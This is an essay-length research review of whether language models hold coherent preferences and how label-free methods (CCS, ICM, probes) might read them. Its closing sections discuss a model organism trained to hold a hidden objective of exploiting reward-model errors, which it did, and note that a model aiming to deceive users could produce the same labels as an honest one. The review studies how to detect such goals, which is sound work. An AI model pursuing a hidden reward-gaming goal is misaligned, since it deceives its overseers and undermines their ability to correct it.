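Mazeika and colleagues report that larger and more capable models did better on every test of coherence. They sampled triples of outcomes and looked for cycles, which appeared in less than 1% of triples for the largest models. Coin flips would produce cycles in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers to three comparisons are circular. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices more accurately in larger models.

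The researchers also tested whether models satisfy the expected utility property from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. They estimated a utility for each lottery from the model's choices, then compared it with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. The gap shrank as models scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. The same trend held for events with no stated odds, such as a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028, where the model has to supply its own probabilities.

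Two further results concern whether the utilities do more than summarize the models' answers. Linear probes predicted an outcome's fitted utility from a model's activations, and in larger models the probes' estimates predicted the model's preferences nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

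Preferences like these would pass the ranking test for the refund chatbot, but so would a preference for the outcome with the longer description. A probe that predicts utilities could be detecting how pleasant an outcome sounds. The museum question is closer to ordinary conversation than a choice between "A" and "B", but it is still hypothetical, and the answer has no real consequences.

### Option order and the missing neutral answer

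Some models picked "A" whichever outcome was listed first. GPT-4o did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it took $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, in either order. Mazeika and colleagues reasonably interpret the constant "A" as how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Averaging over the two orders made the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices.

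But the averaging also imposes one of the rules that a consistency test would check. If p(X, Y) is the probability of choosing X when X comes first, the average preference for X is:

½ [p(X, Y) + 1 − p(Y, X)]

Averaging a model's preferences over both orders of the options uses the same formula that CCS uses to turn two probabilities into one answer. The averaged preferences for X over Y and for Y over X always add up to one, even for a model that answers "A" every time. Good results after averaging are therefore evidence for transitivity but not for antisymmetry.

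The utilities of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini changed little across seven languages, or when the prompts had typing errors, different labels for the options, or long passages of unrelated software code before the question. The rankings therefore do not come from one quirk of phrasing. But every variation still made the model choose between options.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o still values lives differently by country when it can choose "no preference". Mazeika and colleagues had reported that the model would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. When GPT-4o compared lives from the same countries on a four-point scale with no middle option, the new study again found a hierarchy. On a five-point scale with a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it in 100% of comparisons.

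Neither result shows which answer reflects the model's real preferences. Developers train assistants to say that all lives have equal value, so "no preference" could be a trained reply that hides a slight leaning. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny such a preference if asked outright. But the leaning could also be a tie-breaker that affects only forced choices.

GPT-4o is not unusual in this respect. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked for their stated preferences, and they did so 48.2% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. The study then left these answers out because the ties would have made it impossible to build detailed rankings. Forced-choice questions don't allow such answers, so the preferences they produce are complete by design.

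The ten-to-one figure also depends on how little the model responds to quantity. To compute such figures, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country, U(N) = a · ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is:

exchange rate = e^((difference in b) / a)

Suppose b differs by 0.23 between two countries. If a is 1, the exchange rate is about 1.3 lives for one. If a is 0.1, so that the model hardly distinguishes 10 lives from 100, the same difference in b makes the rate about ten for one. A large ratio can thus come from a small preference between countries combined with a weak response to the number of lives.

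The prompt is also ambiguous because it asks about the state of the world an outcome implies, and an outcome can imply more than it states. News that 100 people in Norway have recovered from cholera also implies an outbreak, which would be more surprising there than in a country where cholera is common. Someone could therefore find this news less welcome than the same news from such a country without valuing Norwegians less.

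### Finer tests of coherence

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether preferences between two outcomes stay consistent when one of them improves. They took outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* list and had a language model write seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. One set might range from a river clean enough for boats to one clean enough to drink from. They kept the 100 sets whose order another model reliably confirmed, then compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one.

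When choosing between two versions from the same ladder, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. When the versions were compared with unrelated outcomes instead, only 59.5% of the seven-step ladders rose without a reversal. Scores didn't consistently increase with model size. Without written reasoning, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 25.3%, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Letting the models reason first raised the scores to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, respectively.

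These figures weaken the claim that coherence comes with capability, although Ajayi and colleagues point out that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. The strict test is also a somewhat odd measure of coherence, because one small dip fails a whole sequence while a flat sequence passes. A model can therefore score well by ignoring the improvements. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1% with reasoning, and its curves were notably flat.

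GLM-4.5 Base, the only base model in the study, had the opposite problem. Its strict score was the lowest, at 10.1%, but its choices followed a rising trend more closely than those of almost every other model. Ajayi and colleagues scored it from its exact word probabilities, which can reveal dips too small to show up in 20 answers. The base model's preferences seem to be roughly but not precisely ordered.

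Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether inconsistencies in models' choices are only noise around one ranking. Seven openly available models compared 50 jokes, 50 potential victims in dilemmas about a runaway car, 50 US cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. If a model has one ranking with uniform noise, and it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. In nearly every combination of model and task, violations of this rule were larger than such noise could explain, even with the prompt and the order of options held fixed.

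The test assumes that every item has the same amount of noise. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a model that gives each outcome its own variance, so it can produce some of these violations. For example, suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 8, 0.1 and 0.1. The fitted model predicts that B will be chosen over C 99% of the time, but A over C only 76% of the time. Cycles are stronger evidence, because no single set of average utilities can produce them. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B preferred to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

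Chawla and colleagues propose that each answer comes from one of several consistent rankings, chosen at random, much as a majority vote among three characters with consistent rankings can produce cyclic preferences. They suggest that models absorb these rankings from millions of writers and many raters with incompatible values. Such a mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. In the car dilemmas, the mixture needed the equivalent of almost five rankings for a 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model, 2.6 for human respondents and one for Google's Gemma 4 31B.

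The results on city populations make the rankings look less like value systems. Cities have only one correct order by size, but the mixture needed almost five rankings for OLMo 3 7B. It seems more likely that a small model combines several rough ways of guessing a city's size than that it contains five opinions about it. The method also recovered the true number of rankings less reliably when simulated data contained five. Chawla and colleagues claim only that models behave as if they had several rankings, not that they have found a mechanism.

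Chawla and colleagues found many more violations than *Utility Engineering* did, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. *Utility Engineering* used very different outcomes, which should produce few cycles because outcomes as far apart as an asteroid strike and a kayak are easy to rank. Chawla and colleagues used fifty jokes, which are much closer to one another, and their models were smaller than the largest ones in *Utility Engineering*.

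### Whose ranking it is

Even a perfectly coherent preference ranking doesn't show whether the preferences belong to the model or to a character it is playing. Mazeika and colleagues had a Llama model play various American politicians and fitted utilities to each one's choices. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump 0.13. A short instruction can therefore make the same model produce a very different ranking. The ranking a chatbot gives without such an instruction may belong to the Assistant character, and there is no evidence that it persists when the model plays someone else.

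The training text is another possible source. Models from different developers had increasingly similar utilities as they became more capable, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data is the cause. This similarity fits their view that values emerge from the data, but more capable models may also just be better at predicting what people generally say they prefer. In that case, the utilities would reflect the models' beliefs about people rather than their own values.

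A model's answers may also reflect a guess about what the questioner wants to hear. The professor's opinion was a strong enough cue to mislead most methods in the tests by Canavan and colleagues, and smaller cues have effects too. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, the researchers had the model rate the same cover letters in the role of a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The role significantly changed the preferences implied by the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism.

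A preference from any of these sources could still matter if it guided the model's behavior. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested one way it might do so in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven chat models and four kinds of outcome, including lives saved in different countries and US policy proposals. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, so the preferences were coherent by the usual standard.

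The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt said that if the model's work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Panels of language models, which did not see the prizes, compared work done for a high-ranked outcome with work done for a low-ranked one. The work for high-ranked outcomes won 51.2% of comparisons, which is not distinguishable from chance, and no model did significantly better work for those outcomes on any task.

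The models could have done better work, since work written after a plea to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons against work from the same prompt without the plea. The sponsor's cause also had some effect, as a harmful one lowered the win rate to 40.5% against a prompt with no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices aren't evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model. Their result covers only the quality of written work, and they cite another study in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and which requests they refused. A model might also doubt that the sponsor exists, though it could doubt this for harmful causes too.

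### What ICM recovers when the prompt names a value

The experiments above measure consistency, whereas ICM imposes it. Alizadeh and colleagues applied ICM to moral judgments, and its labels agreed well with crowd workers' labels on two benchmarks, Norm Bank and ETHICS. On Norm Bank, three of the four models were slightly more accurate after further training on ICM's labels than after training on human labels.

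Each prompt names a moral concept, and ICM labels the examples by that concept as the base model understands it. One example describes someone feeding expired meat to a neighbor's dog, followed by the claim "What I did was clearly wrong", which the model labels true or false. Others ask whether an excuse is reasonable or which of two experiences is more pleasant. A person who finds their neighbors' moral rules absurd could give the same labels, because doing so requires only knowing the rules.

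The results are therefore good evidence that base models have learned what people condemn, but no evidence about what the models would do. The third benchmark, on human rights, is weaker even as a test of moral knowledge. Some statements that a model must affirm, such as that women have the right to equal pay, are false as descriptions of the law in some countries, so an accurate answer could count as an error. All the models made fewer errors when the statement was that a group should have the right. Alizadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have learned people's aspirations, but one would also expect this if the original wording confuses facts with ideals.

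The same limit applies to ICM's "helpful and harmless" labels for chatbot responses. A model whose own goal was to deceive its users could produce the same labels.

Changing the claim to "I would choose response A" wouldn't solve this, because in a base model "I" refers to whoever is writing the text, and the labels for any consistent writer could predict one another. ICM's failure on the poems about the sun also suggests that a model's unusual goal might be as hard to find as one person's unusual taste, unless the goal were already prominent whenever the model compared two responses.

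### Testing a method on a model with a known goal

Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 10,196 forced choices to match the votes of simulated citizens. The result is close to a model organism for testing methods that read a model's goals. But it would be an easy test, because they trained the model to answer the same kind of question that those methods would use.

A better candidate is the model that Anthropic researchers described in a March 2025 study of auditing. They first trained it on invented documents about errors in reward models, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors, and it went on to exploit others that appeared only in the documents. This suggests that it had acquired a general objective of pleasing reward models. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three identified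 it.

A test of a label-free consistency method on a model like this could have four steps:

1. Write pairs of responses that differ in four ways: which one reward models supposedly favor, which one the user would like better, which is longer and which is more polite. Vary the four independently, so that any two of them agree on only half the pairs.
2. Run CCS on the activations, with prompts that ask which response the model would rather give, or use ICM to label the claim "I would rather give response A". Fix the wording, the layer and the sign in advance, without using the hidden objective, because in real use nobody would know it.
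3. Compare the method's answers with each of the four features. If the method has found the objective, its answers should match what reward models supposedly favor on nearly every pair and match the other features about half the time.
4. Repeat the test on a copy of the model that read the documents but never learned to exploit the errors.

The last step matters because the trained model also knows what reward models supposedly favor. A probe could read that belief and get a perfect score without detecting any goal. The copy has the same belief but was not trained to act on it, so a method that gives the same answers for both models has detected only the belief. Testing models with different objectives would also help, since a method that always found a preference for high ratings would look successful on this model.

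Success on a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a goal, would not guarantee that the method works on goals a model acquired unintentionally. Deliberate training may make a goal unusually prominent, and Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that success on a model organism may not carry over to other models. Researchers also need independent evidence that the model organism has the goal, as Cooney and colleagues found for hidden beliefs. In the auditing study, the best evidence of the goal is that the model exploited errors it had not learned to exploit in training.

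A different approach would use a method for eliciting beliefs to check whether the model represents the statement "I want X" as true. This assumes that the method finds the model's own beliefs, that "I" refers to the system making the choices and not to a character it is simulating, and that the model is right about its own goals. A model could pursue a goal without representing that it has that goal.
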